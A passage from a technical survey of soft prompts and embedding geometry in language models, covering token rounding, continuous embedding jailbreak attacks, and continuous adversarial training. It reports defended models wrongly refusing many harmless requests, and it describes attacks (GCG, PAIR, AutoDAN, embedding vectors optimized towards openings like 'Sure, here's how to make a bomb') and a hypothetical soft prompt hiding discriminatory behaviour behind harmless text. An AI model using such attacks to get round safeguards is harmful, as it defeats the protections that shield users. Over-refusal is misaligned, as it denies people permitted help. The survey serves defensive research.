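It is less clear why the penalty helps, since it pulls vectors towards the centroid and not towards any token. Chacko and colleagues plot the centroid of Llama 2's embedding table and infer that most tokens lie near it because its 4,096 coordinates are all close to zero. That doesn't follow, because small differences add up over thousands of coordinates. The coordinates of GPT-J's centroid average only about 0.027, yet a typical token is 1.0 units from it.

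A likelier explanation is that the penalty keeps vectors from moving far from all the tokens, which shortens the distance to the nearest token in the final step. Pulling the vectors toward the centroid μ after optimization would not have the same effect. If all token embeddings e_i are equally far from μ, the one nearest to x has the largest (x − μ) · (e_i − μ), and shrinking x − μ leaves that ranking unchanged. So the penalty has to be applied during optimization.

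### Prompt waywardness

Rounding sometimes gives perfectly readable text that has nothing to do with what the vectors do. *Prompt Waywardness* put forward the hypothesis that for any task and any text, some soft prompt does the task almost as well as the best one and still rounds to that text. To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues minimized

L(p) + γ · ‖p − E(text)‖² / n

where E(text) is the matrix of the chosen text's embeddings, n is its number of tokens, and γ sets how strongly the prompt is drawn to the text. They tried five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large with 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. On average, the rounded prompts overlapped with the chosen text by 94%, and accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to an unrestricted soft prompt. One prompt rated film reviews on a five-point scale with 50.5% accuracy, about as well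 as unrestricted prompts, while rounding to a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range.

Rounding to a correct description of the task did not help either. The average accuracy loss was about 1.5% whether prompts rounded to true task definitions or to irrelevant text.

Part of the explanation is that each token is the nearest token to infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can respond to two of those vectors in completely different ways. The effect was stronger in larger models. The accuracy loss on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short texts were harder to imitate, and with only four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

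Training started these prompts at the chosen text and penalized them for moving away from it, so the experiment shows that misleading prompts exist, but not that ordinary training usually produces them. Among the few tokens that changed, "terrible" replaced an original token in two of the film-review prompts, and "Category" appeared in a news-sorting prompt. Other replacements, such as "Messi" and "GoPro", make no obvious sense. Still, the task-related replacements fit the earlier finding by Lester and colleagues that the names of a task's answers turn up among a trained prompt's neighbours.

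The nearest tokens are therefore not a safe guide to what an unfamiliar prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* describes a hypothetical company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows customers the harmless text formed by the nearest tokens, while the vectors make the model discriminate against a minority. Customers could not detect this by running the text themselves.

### Replacing trained vectors by their neighbours

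*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides the best evidence that nearest tokens can carry part of a prompt's effect. The paper studies object detection in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. It trains one to three vectors per dataset on ten labelled images and places them in the input of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text. It then replaces each trained vector with its nearest text token, or with the nearest vector the model produces for a small patch of an image.

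Over nine datasets, the average detection score (out of 100) was 8.9 without the trained vectors and 13.1 with them. Replacing the vectors with the nearest text tokens gave 9.9, and replacing them with the nearest image patches gave 5.3. Text tokens therefore kept about a quarter of the average gain, or a third on the six datasets where they beat the baseline. Image patches did worse than no prompt, mainly because the model stopped producing usable detections on three datasets. These figures, from the appendix, don't support the main text's claim that the replacements retain most of the gain.

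Even the quarter may be an overestimate. All the vectors started as the embedding of a space, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point, so some of the remaining gain could come from having an extra space or two in the input. The study also uses one baseline score per dataset, although some prompts put the text before the image and others put it after, and that order alone can change the score. Running the same inputs with untrained spaces would separate these effects from the effect of training.

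### Asking the model what a prompt means

Rounding treats each vector separately and returns one token per vector. Alternatively, the model can be asked to describe the whole soft prompt. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tested this on Gemma 3 4B with four vectors trained to reproduce the effect of the instruction "Be concise." When placed before the user's message, the vectors closed 97% of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. But when asked what the vectors meant, the model gave garbled answers such as "Rewrite."

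The author then trained the vectors inside sentence frames such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". These vectors worked about equally well, closing 99% of the gap, and the model now described them as "Be concise." A prompt for answering in Spanish gave a similar result. With the usual placement, the model wrote its explanations in Spanish, but with a frame it described the prompt as "Speak in Spanish."

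The vectors for both targets were trained to copy a text, so a suitable text was known to exist. A third target came from steering the model towards dramatic literary prose. For this target, the framed vectors closed only 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for the usual placement, and the model's descriptions of them included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." That phrase may have the same effect as the vectors, which could be tested by typing it in and measuring how much of the gap it closes.

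In a small experiment, the study of object detection trained ten vectors to make a 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply lists of numbers without any instruction, which the model did with 86% to 100% accuracy. The model's answers about what the vectors meant also depended on context. When asked about the vectors alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts, but when real numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often named the operation correctly. Rounding didn't help, because in all four prompts all ten vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol that could be one of the barely trained tokens near the centroid.

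Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, took the activations that a soft prompt produces at some layer of the model and inserted them at the end of a list of task descriptions, so that the model would continue the list with a description of the prompt's task. For a film-review prompt, Llama 2 7B generated "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions were better for longer prompts and for prompts that were more effective at their task.

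The descriptions could also reveal unwanted shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on a dataset in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. When such words appeared in the descriptions, the model's predictions tended to be biased in the same direction. But they stress that the descriptions do not work as replacements for the vectors and may not make the model answer in the required form.

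The detection study used descriptions as replacements for the trained vectors. With the vectors in place, the model described the objects in each training image. These descriptions were then condensed into one instruction, which was given to the model without the vectors. Over 20 datasets, the average score was 12.5, compared with 10.8 for the class names alone and 14.7 for the vectors themselves. But the same procedure without the vectors scored 12.2, so using them to produce the descriptions added 0.3 points on average. It raised the score on ten datasets and lowered it on the other ten.

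### Why some conversions work

How much of a soft prompt's gain survives in text depends heavily on when real tokens are introduced. Wen and colleagues computed the loss on real tokens at every step and achieved more than half of the gain with text. In the detection study, replacing the vectors with tokens only after optimization kept about a quarter. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the penalty experiments support the same conclusion on identical requests.

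Descriptions seem to work best when a short phrase can name the behaviour, such as being concise or adding numbers, and when the vectors appear in the same context as in training. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt met both conditions less well. Its vectors made the model question and check its intermediate results throughout a long solution. Written instructions to check its work closed at most 2.1% of the gap to the model the prompt was meant to imitate, while the vectors closed 87%. When only the answer tokens could attend to the vectors, 80% of the improvement remained, compared with 33% when only the question tokens could. The vectors therefore acted mainly while the model was writing its answer.

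Zhang and colleagues found that plain instructions with the same intent as the trained prompt were not enough. They conclude that the prompt does not encode a message that can be put into words, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A text optimized for the purpose, or one containing worked solutions full of checks, might do better.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for a 20-token suffix that would reproduce the effect of a steering vector for German. With 20 free vectors in place of the tokens, Gemma 2 2B answered in German on 97% of prompts and Qwen3 1.7B on 93%, better than with the tokens the search had found. Since a user can get German by simply asking for it, the shortfall came from the search rather than from a lack of suitable text. Rounding can fall short for the same reason. A failed rounded prompt shows only that the nearest text does not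 work, and other text still might.

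## Limiting the search to the neighbourhood of real tokens

Rounding often fails because the optimized vector is far from every token. One remedy is to restrict the attack to vectors in a region around the real tokens, but this doesn't guarantee that any new text produces those vectors or has the same effect.

### Shapes of the search region

In this table, v is the token the attacker starts from, E(v) is its embedding, x is the attacked vector, and μ_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate k over all tokens.

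| Limit | Condition on x | Unreachable vectors it still admits |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around a token | ‖x − E(v)‖ ≤ ε | Everything in the ball except the token itself and any others inside |
| Cap on the norm | ‖x‖ ≤ R | Vectors of ordinary length in directions where no token lies |
| Cap on each coordinate | μ_k − α·s_k ≤ x_k ≤ μ_k + α·s_k | Vectors near the corners of the box, far from all tokens |
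| Hull of all tokens | x = Σ w_i e_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1 | Blends of unrelated tokens, including the centroid |
| Hull of a word's substitutes | the same, with weight only on listed substitutes | Blends of those substitutes |

The caps are very loose. In the simple model of GPT-J's embedding table, a norm cap at the length of a token (1.99) allows random vectors 2.77 units from the nearest token, nearly twice the usual distance between two tokens. The coordinate cap can be even looser. The squares of the s_k add up to the average squared distance from the centroid, so a corner of the box lies about α times as far from the centroid as a typical token does, which is 7 units in GPT-J when α = 7.

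The hull of all tokens is much tighter. In the same simple model, where residuals have length r and are at right angles, a blend whose heaviest token has weight w lies r√(1 − 2w + Σ w_i²) from that token. Since Σ w_i² is at most w, this distance is at most r√(1 − w), which is always below 1.0 in GPT-J. The hull also contains every real token, so a model that was safe on every sequence of n hull vectors would be safe on every text of n tokens. But the hull excludes some vectors that are very close to real tokens. For example, stretching a token's residual by 1% moves the token's vector only 0.01 units but takes it outside the hull.

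A hull of substitutes might include "film", "movie" and "picture" at one position. With five options at each of 20 positions, it covers about 95 trillion texts, all of which a user could type. It also contains blends of the substitutes, which no text can produce, though the token nearest to a blend will usually be one of the substitutes. The weakness of this limit is that it excludes any rewording that nobody listed or that changes the number of tokens.

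### Choosing epsilon

The ball is the most common limit, and how strict it is depends on its radius ε relative to the spacing between tokens. Shravan's measurements imply that two tokens are typically about 1.3 units apart in Llama-3.2-1B and about 136 units apart in GPT-OSS-120B. An ε of 0.05 is therefore about 4% of the spacing in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.04% in GPT-OSS-120B. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) used 0.05 for six models from several families, so the limit may be stricter in some than in others.

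*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets ε relative to the average length of each model's token embeddings. This removes most of the difference in scale between models, but it doesn't account for the offset that tokens share, which adds to their length but not to the distances between them. In GPT-J, 5% of the average length is 0.10 units, or 7% of the typical spacing between tokens. If the embeddings had the same length but no shared offset, 0.10 units would be 3.5% of the spacing.

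The type of norm matters at least as much. If ε limits each coordinate separately, an ε of 0.05 lets a vector of 4,096 numbers move up to 3.2 units, more than twice the typical spacing in GPT-J.

### Near a prompt without being a new one

A better yardstick is the distance D from a token's embedding e_i to its nearest neighbour in the table. Suppose x lies less than D/2 from e_i. For any other token embedding e_j, the triangle inequality gives

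‖x − e_j‖ ≥ ‖e_i − e_j‖ − ‖x − e_i‖ > D − D/2 = D/2 > ‖x − e_i‖

So e_i is the nearest token to x. If this holds at every position, rounding returns the original prompt. The proof works for any norm, including the largest coordinate difference, but not for rounding by cosine similarity.

An attack that succeeds within this limit stays very close to real text, but the nearest text is the request that the model already refused. Some other text may have the same effect, but the small distance is not evidence that such text exists. The vectors in Li and colleagues' attack also rounded back to the original request, though nobody measured whether they stayed within half the distance to the nearest other token.

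When ε is between D/2 and D, where D is the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, a vector in the ball can round to a different token even though the ball contains only one. A second token enters the ball when ε reaches D, and it is often only a variant of the same word. D varies from token to token. In GPT-J, the closest sampled pair is 0.043 apart, so vectors around either token are guaranteed to round back to it only up to an ε of about 0.02. For a token whose nearest neighbour is 1.0 away, the guarantee extends to 0.5. It would be sensible to report ε along with the share of tokens for which it is below D/2.

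*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. It used an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, which was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap, so each ball contained exactly one text. The paper then computed guaranteed bounds on how two first-layer attention heads behave throughout a region. Both heads looked perfectly stable over the small balls, but they differed over regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. There, one head's most-attended position was provably stable in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other's in 0% to 57%.

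### Attacks under a limit

Limiting the search doesn't always weaken an attack. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) tested the coordinate cap on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attack gives the model only free vectors, without the harmful question. An optimizer adjusts these vectors in signed steps of 0.009 until the model produces a target opening such as "Sure, here's how to make a bomb". After each step, the attack clips every coordinate to the range μ_k ± α·s_k. An attack counted as successful if the reply began with the target opening, contained no refusal phrases and did not consist mostly of repeated tokens. The table shows success after 1,000 steps.

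| Free vectors | α = 5 | α = 7 | α = 10 | α = 20 | No clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 63% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| 40 | 83% | 82% | 62% | not reported | 62% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 45% | not reported | 30% |

With a single vector, tight clipping nearly stopped the attack. With 40 or 100 vectors, the attack did best, or tied for best, under the tightest clipping tested. Without clipping, the success rate with 40 vectors fell from 83% after 100 steps to 62% after 1,000, because long optimization made the model repeat itself. Clipping at α = 5 prevented this decline. Tightly clipping each vector therefore does little to stop an attacker who has many vectors, which fits Fort's finding that control grows with the number of attacked positions.

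These vectors were not necessarily near any token. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the tokens reach only a little over four standard deviations from the mean, so a box at α = 5 extends beyond almost all of them. The results show that attacks work inside a region scaled to the embedding table, but not how often they would still succeed if each vector had to stay within half the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour.

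A larger ε can even lower the success rate of attacks that need precision. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) perturbed the embeddings of reasoning problems given to Llama 3 8B, with ε from 0.005 to 0.05, to find cases where the model's reasoning breaks down but its final answer does not change. The success rate usually peaked in the middle of that range.

### Training on limited perturbations

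Developers can use limited attacks to make a model more robust. In adversarial training, each step attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights so that the model resists the attack. Text attacks make this very slow. GCG, a widely used text attack, appends a suffix to the request and repeatedly swaps the suffix's tokens, using gradients to choose candidates. R2D2, an earlier training method, needed 2,570 passes through the model to compute one GCG example.

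Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the text attack with a perturbation inside a ball, which takes 20 passes. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds no tokens. It perturbs the embeddings of the harmful request itself for ten steps, to make a harmful reply more likely, and then trains the model to lower

−log p(refusal | E(x) + δ) + log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

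where δ is the perturbation. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and the last term keeps the model useful. The table shows the success of three text attacks on 40 harmful requests before and after training. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works.

| Model | ε | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
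| Gemma 2B | 0.1 or 0.3 | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.1 or 0.3 | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.075 | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

For the first two models, the main text gives an ε of 0.1 and the appendix 0.3.

Most of the robustness came from the perturbations. The same paper introduces a variant called CAPO, which trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful reply and needs no ordinary prompts. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma this way without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With a one-step perturbation, it fell by 62.5 points.

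Training against vectors that no text produces protects against real text, but it can't do so by covering the attack texts in advance. If these models' embedding tables resemble GPT-J's, then for most tokens, a ball around the embedding with a radius of 5% of the average embedding length contains no other token. A GCG suffix also adds tokens, so it lies outside the training region whatever the value of ε. The suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's own positions, because in these models each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. The protection must therefore come from how later positions process the request. The perturbations apparently train the model to refuse even when the signs of harm are distorted.

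Trained models were harder to attack inside the ball, but without that limit the attack still drove its loss to zero on every one of them. A model can therefore resist text attacks much better after training and still fail to resist an unlimited embedding attack.

### A theory of the radius

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical account of this transfer, using a linear transformer that predicts a number from N worked examples in its input. During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the adversary changes the last M examples themselves, before embedding, by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

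(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings helps against changes to the input.

The result is suggestive, but the model has no softmax and its inputs are continuous numbers, not tokens. A smaller bound on the worst an adversary can do also doesn't prove that the actual error falls. The solution that Fu and Wang derive shows a drawback of a large radius ε. For a given embedding matrix, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, so the model becomes robust by responding less to its input. In their experiments with real models, the answer quality of Vicuna 7B trained with CAT also deteriorated rapidly as ε rose to 0.1.

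The formula also gives a better result when the embedding matrix's singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore extended CAT with a penalty on the variance of the singular values and tested it on six models. On Vicuna, the penalty raised the win rate of the model's answers against those of an older OpenAI model from 37% to 65%, and GCG's success rate from 13% to 16%. On Llama 2 7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 24% to 16% at almost the same answer quality. But on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the win rate from 46% to 30%.

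These comparisons don't isolate the penalty, because the penalized runs also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT. The lower weight alone could preserve answer quality. Changing the penalty's strength fivefold made little consistent difference, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimizer's rescaling of gradients.

If the embedding table is off-centre, the penalty would also act mainly on the offset that all tokens share. GPT-J's centroid alone gives its table a singular value of at least √50,257 × 1.718 ≈ 385, while the residuals correspond to singular values of about 3.5 on average. Centring the table and checking whether robustness changes might be a simpler test of the theory.

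### What a ball around the request misses

The PAIR column in the CAT results shows that training barely helped Mistral against rewritten requests and did not help Phi-3-mini at all. *MIXAT* (2025) examined this weakness on four models. It measures robustness by the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks works. The attacks include GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and persuasive paraphrases.

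In half of the training batches, MixAT, the method it proposes, rewrites the request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings within a ball centred on the rewritten version instead of the original, with ε = 0.075. The table compares MixAT with CAT and with training on paraphrases without perturbations.

| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
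| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

On Llama 3, CAT cut GCG's success from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests, slightly more than before training. MixAT reduced PAIR's success to 2.5%. Training on paraphrases alone had the opposite weakness, leaving GCG at 52.5%. Training within the ball seems to teach the model to resist distortions of a familiar request. A persuasive rewrite has the embeddings of a different request, which may lie far outside any ball small enough to keep the model useful.

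Combining the two kinds of training data does not fully explain the gain. In a variant that trained on plain paraphrases and on perturbed requests separately, at least one attack worked on 22.5% of requests to Zephyr and 37.5% to Llama 3. Drawing the ball around the paraphrase lowered the rate on both models. MixAT's improvement over CAT was smaller on Mistral 7B, where at least one attack worked on 52.5% of requests after MixAT training and 95% after CAT.

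The defended models were protected partly because they refused too much. On 250 harmless requests designed to provoke mistaken refusals, the undefended models complied at least 98% of the time, the CAT models 42% to 52% and the MixAT models 40% to 74%. Attack success rates also varied widely between runs. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT version of Zephyr succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, so small differences between methods mean little, but the difference between CAT and MixAT is too large and consistent to be noise.

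Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, give two reasons adversarial training can fail. It may not find the worst perturbation near a request, or the training requests may not represent the ways people ask for harmful things. Hu and colleagues argue that existing methods address the first problem and neglect the second, and that this is why trained models can still comply with a harmful request put in the past tense or translated into another language.

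Their remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to match a given reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful reply, kept the 16 most effective and applied CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts. They set ε to infinity, so only the number of steps limited the perturbation. The trained models resisted attacks considerably better than models trained with earlier methods. A carefully chosen radius is therefore not essential, at least when there are few steps and the training prompts are varied.

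Some of the remaining weakness is unrelated to the search region. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) kept the perturbations of CAT, CAPO and MixAT unchanged and gave more weight to the examples with the highest loss. For Mistral 7B, this cut the average success rate of four kinds of text attack from 10% to 5.6% with CAT and from 44% to 21% with CAPO. One version cut the average to zero on Llama 3 8B, but that model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

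Training on embedding perturbations protects against text attacks less reliably outside chat models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers reward models, which grade text rather than write it. Stronger training on embedding perturbations did not reliably protect them against attacks that insert content into the graded text, and sometimes made them more vulnerable. Training on inserted text protected them against word swaps better than training on embedding perturbations did.

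## Observing how models treat vectors that match no token

Models learn something useful from adversarial training, which feeds them vectors that no text produces. This suggests that they handle vectors close to real tokens in an orderly way. One can test how a model handles vectors farther away by putting an arbitrary vector into a prompt and asking the model what the vector means.

### Definitions of random vectors

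mwatkins did this with GPT-J, using the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" with a random vector in place of the word. The experiment drew 100 vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. Nearly all real tokens lie about 1 unit away. GPT-J mostly answered with fluent definitions, whose themes depended on the distance.

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
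|---|---|
| 0 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| About 1 | members of groups, people with authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| 2 to 200 | small, round or flat things, holes, cloth, metal, animals, plants |
| Above 500 | members of a group with some common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, where there are no tokens. In the comments, Jan Kulveit guessed that vectors at these distances are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander", but nobody tested this.

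A later experiment in the series drew 1,000 random vectors at distances between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. Of the definitions GPT-J generated for them, 63% were about group membership, and four generic themes together accounted for 94%. These vectors resemble real tokens in norm and raw cosine, but GPT-J's definitions give them hardly any specific meaning.

The same request gave similar answers in fifteen other base models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and OpenLLaMA. Some answers matched word for word. For example, GPT-2 XL, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B all defined some vectors as "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

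### How a word loses its meaning

mwatkins (2024), in *Mapping the semantic void II*, took ten words that GPT-J defines well and moved each one's vector along the straight line from the centroid through the word. The vector for "broccoli" starts about 1 unit from the centroid. GPT-J still described a vegetable when the vector was 145 units out, and only beyond that did the definition change to membership of a group. In the other direction, the vegetable survived down to a distance of about 0.53, where a member of the British Royal Family briefly replaced it. "London" remained a city or a capital from about 0.49 to 201.

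Another experiment added random noise to the embeddings of the same ten words, and traces of the original definitions remained even after a move of 4.6 units. But when each noisy vector was rescaled to its original distance from the centroid, so that only its direction from the centroid changed, almost nothing of the definition remained after a move of more than 1 unit.

These results seem to fit a simple rule, that GPT-J recognizes a word as long as at least half of its residual (the word's vector minus the centroid) is present. On the line towards the centroid, half of the residual is left at a distance of 0.5. Random noise barely overlaps with the residual, so it leaves nearly all of it in place. A vector that moves 1 unit while staying at distance 1 from the centroid keeps 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5 of the residual.

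The rule also predicts how the model defines vectors between two words. For each of the 45 possible pairs, mwatkins moved from one word to the other in ten steps, and the definition usually switched about halfway. From "radio" to "laundry", GPT-J described broadcasting until the midpoint, then a place to buy or sell things, then a place where clothes are washed. Blends were rare, though one vector between "Laos" and "trumpet" was defined as a trumpet-like instrument used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. Nobody has tested the rule directly, and it can't explain why words lose their meaning more than 100 units out.

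After an embedding is moved 4.6 units in a random direction, rounding it to the nearest token would almost always return the original word, but GPT-J gives only traces of that word's definition.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) gives more evidence that models respond in an orderly way to vectors that match no token. Moving a word's vector along one direction of meaning, such as soft–hard, shifted models' ratings of the word on other scales, such as kind–cruel, in proportion to the cosine between the two directions.

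### Is GPT-J defining the vector at all?

Joseph Miller's objection about layer normalization applies here too, and a commenter on the second post, jacob_drori, worked it out in detail. Suppose one attention head adds a small component to the vector of the word the model is asked to define, and a later head uses that component to locate the word. If the word's vector is enormous, normalization shrinks the added component to almost nothing. The later head then can't locate the word, so the model gives a generic answer. The commenter had not checked whether GPT-J works this way.

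mwatkins called this the best explanation so far, but became more doubtful after asking GPT-J to define an empty string. With no inserted vector at all, the model answered "A person who is a member of a group." GPT-4's base model reportedly gave the same answer, and at higher temperatures it also produced clergy and small round things.

The empty string shows that such answers don't require an unusual vector, but it still seems to support jacob_drori's explanation, which implies that GPT-J responds to an oversized vector as if the word were missing. It also weakens the original post's suggestion that the themes reveal a crude ontology laid out in shells around the centroid, because many of the themes may be what a model writes when it has to define something it has no information about.

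A commenter called Beige asked whether asking for a dictionary definition had produced such basic concepts, and suggested putting the vectors into a story. mwatkins had tried two other prompts. With "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 became "'to be' or 'to become'", while those farther out changed little. The answers near the centroid depend heavily on the wording, but all three prompts asked for definitions, so the experiment doesn't settle Beige's question. Always choosing the most probable token could also explain some of the oddly specific answers, because few phrases are likely to follow "a member of the Church of".

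### Mixtures of tokens

Some methods deliberately feed models vectors that match no token. A reasoning model normally writes out its reasoning as text, one token at a time, before answering. *Soft Thinking* (2025) replaces each of these tokens with a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities, and requires no training. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) attributes the model's ability to process these mixtures to their position inside the convex hull of all token embeddings.

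Models process vectors that match no token, but with little benefit. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared mixtures of token embeddings with ordinary text on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Average score | Text, sampled at random | Text, most probable token | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
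| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

This seems to happen because the heaviest token dominates. QwQ's predictions after a mixture were nearly identical to those after its heaviest token alone, and very different from those after the second-heaviest. Wu and colleagues also mixed two tokens with weights of 60% and 40%. Both tokens left recognizable signs in the first two or three layers, and then the 40% token faded. This resembles GPT-J's abrupt switch between definitions. When Wu and colleagues added randomness to the weights, mixtures did better than ordinary text.

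In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) replaced single mixtures with their top token and found that the activations barely changed, with an average cosine of 0.996 in QwQ-32B. This is less surprising given that the mixtures had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a mix of 96% one token and 4% another. In the simple model of GPT-J's table, such a mix is only 0.06 units from the main token. The 60–40 mixtures are a harder test because they would be 0.57 units away.

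Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once, may combine the tokens in a blend more evenly. They start with a special mask token at every empty position. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the mask with a blend of the mask and the three or so most likely tokens, without retraining the models. The likely tokens had average cosines of 0.45 to 0.75 with each other, but their average was nearly perpendicular to the mask. A straight-line blend of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is up to 29% shorter than either, so Kawamura and colleagues blended along an arc, which keeps the length fixed. The exact geometry of a blend can matter a great deal for a model that wasn't trained on blends. On a programming benchmark, the model Dream solved 18% of problems with plain masks, 24% with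 straight-line blends and 32% with the arc.

On 70 short test prompts, the models' predictions were closer to the average of the log-probabilities that each ingredient would produce than to the average of the probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities penalizes any continuation that one of the ingredients makes very unlikely. The closer match suggests that the models combine the ingredients, although the comparison did not include predictions from the top token alone.

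Training on mixtures can improve a model's accuracy even if it never uses them afterwards. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, trained Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics problems, blending each correct token with the model's own predicted mixture. Accuracy with ordinary text rose from 44.7% to 48.5%, but the trained model scored only 43.3% when it reasoned in mixtures. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise so that the model can explore different lines of reasoning, which makes mixtures trainable by reinforcement learning.

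Long chains of mixtures can also break down. *SofT-GRPO* describes reasoning that degrades or repeats itself when the mixtures become too unlike the training data. *Soft Thinking* includes a rule for stopping early. Without it, QwQ-32B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 83% to 73%, a difference of only three problems out of 30, and its programming score fell from 63% to 57%.

### Feeding a model its own activations

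A method called Coconut goes further outside the embedding table by feeding the model's last-layer activation back as the next input. These activations are usually far too long. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) measured their average norm in Qwen3-1.7B at about 45, compared with about 3 for token embeddings, and pointed out that rescaling would correct their length but not their direction. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) found that the activations and token embeddings form clearly separate clusters, and suggested this as a reason for Coconut's limited success.

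The vectors' length alone accounts for some of the trouble. *Fill the GAP* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied Monet-7B, a vision-language model that reasons this way. Its fed-back vectors were 4.7 times as long as its image vectors and about 290 times as long as its text embeddings. Rescaling them to the length of image vectors, with no training, raised one benchmark score from 61.3 to 63.3 and another from 70.8 to 71.6. These gains are small, so any remaining problem must come mostly from something other than length.

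Training a model on fed-back activations does not guarantee that it will use them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 on a logic task designed to reward exploring several paths at once. The model scored 99% with or without the fed-back vectors, because it had learned to find the answer directly from the question. By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task scored 94.5% with the vectors and 13.8% without them. Fahes and colleagues found that Coconut reduced Gemma 2 2B's score on the school mathematics problems to 13.6%, about the same as that of a version trained to answer without any reasoning.

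### Image vectors

Vision-language models are the most widely used systems that accept inputs other than tokens, which gives attackers another way to manipulate them. An image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a small network called a projector converts that vector into an input for the language model.

By most measures, these image vectors lie far from text tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that for most patches, the highest cosine with any word embedding was only about 0.1, which is close to what a random vector would reach in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Miao and colleagues' two ratios imply that Monet-7B's image vectors are about 60 times as long as its text embeddings. Image vectors also resemble each other more than text tokens do. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) measured average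 similarities of 0.38 and 0.04, respectively. The paper interprets the difference as redundancy, but a shared offset, like the one in GPT-J's table, would also raise uncentred cosines.

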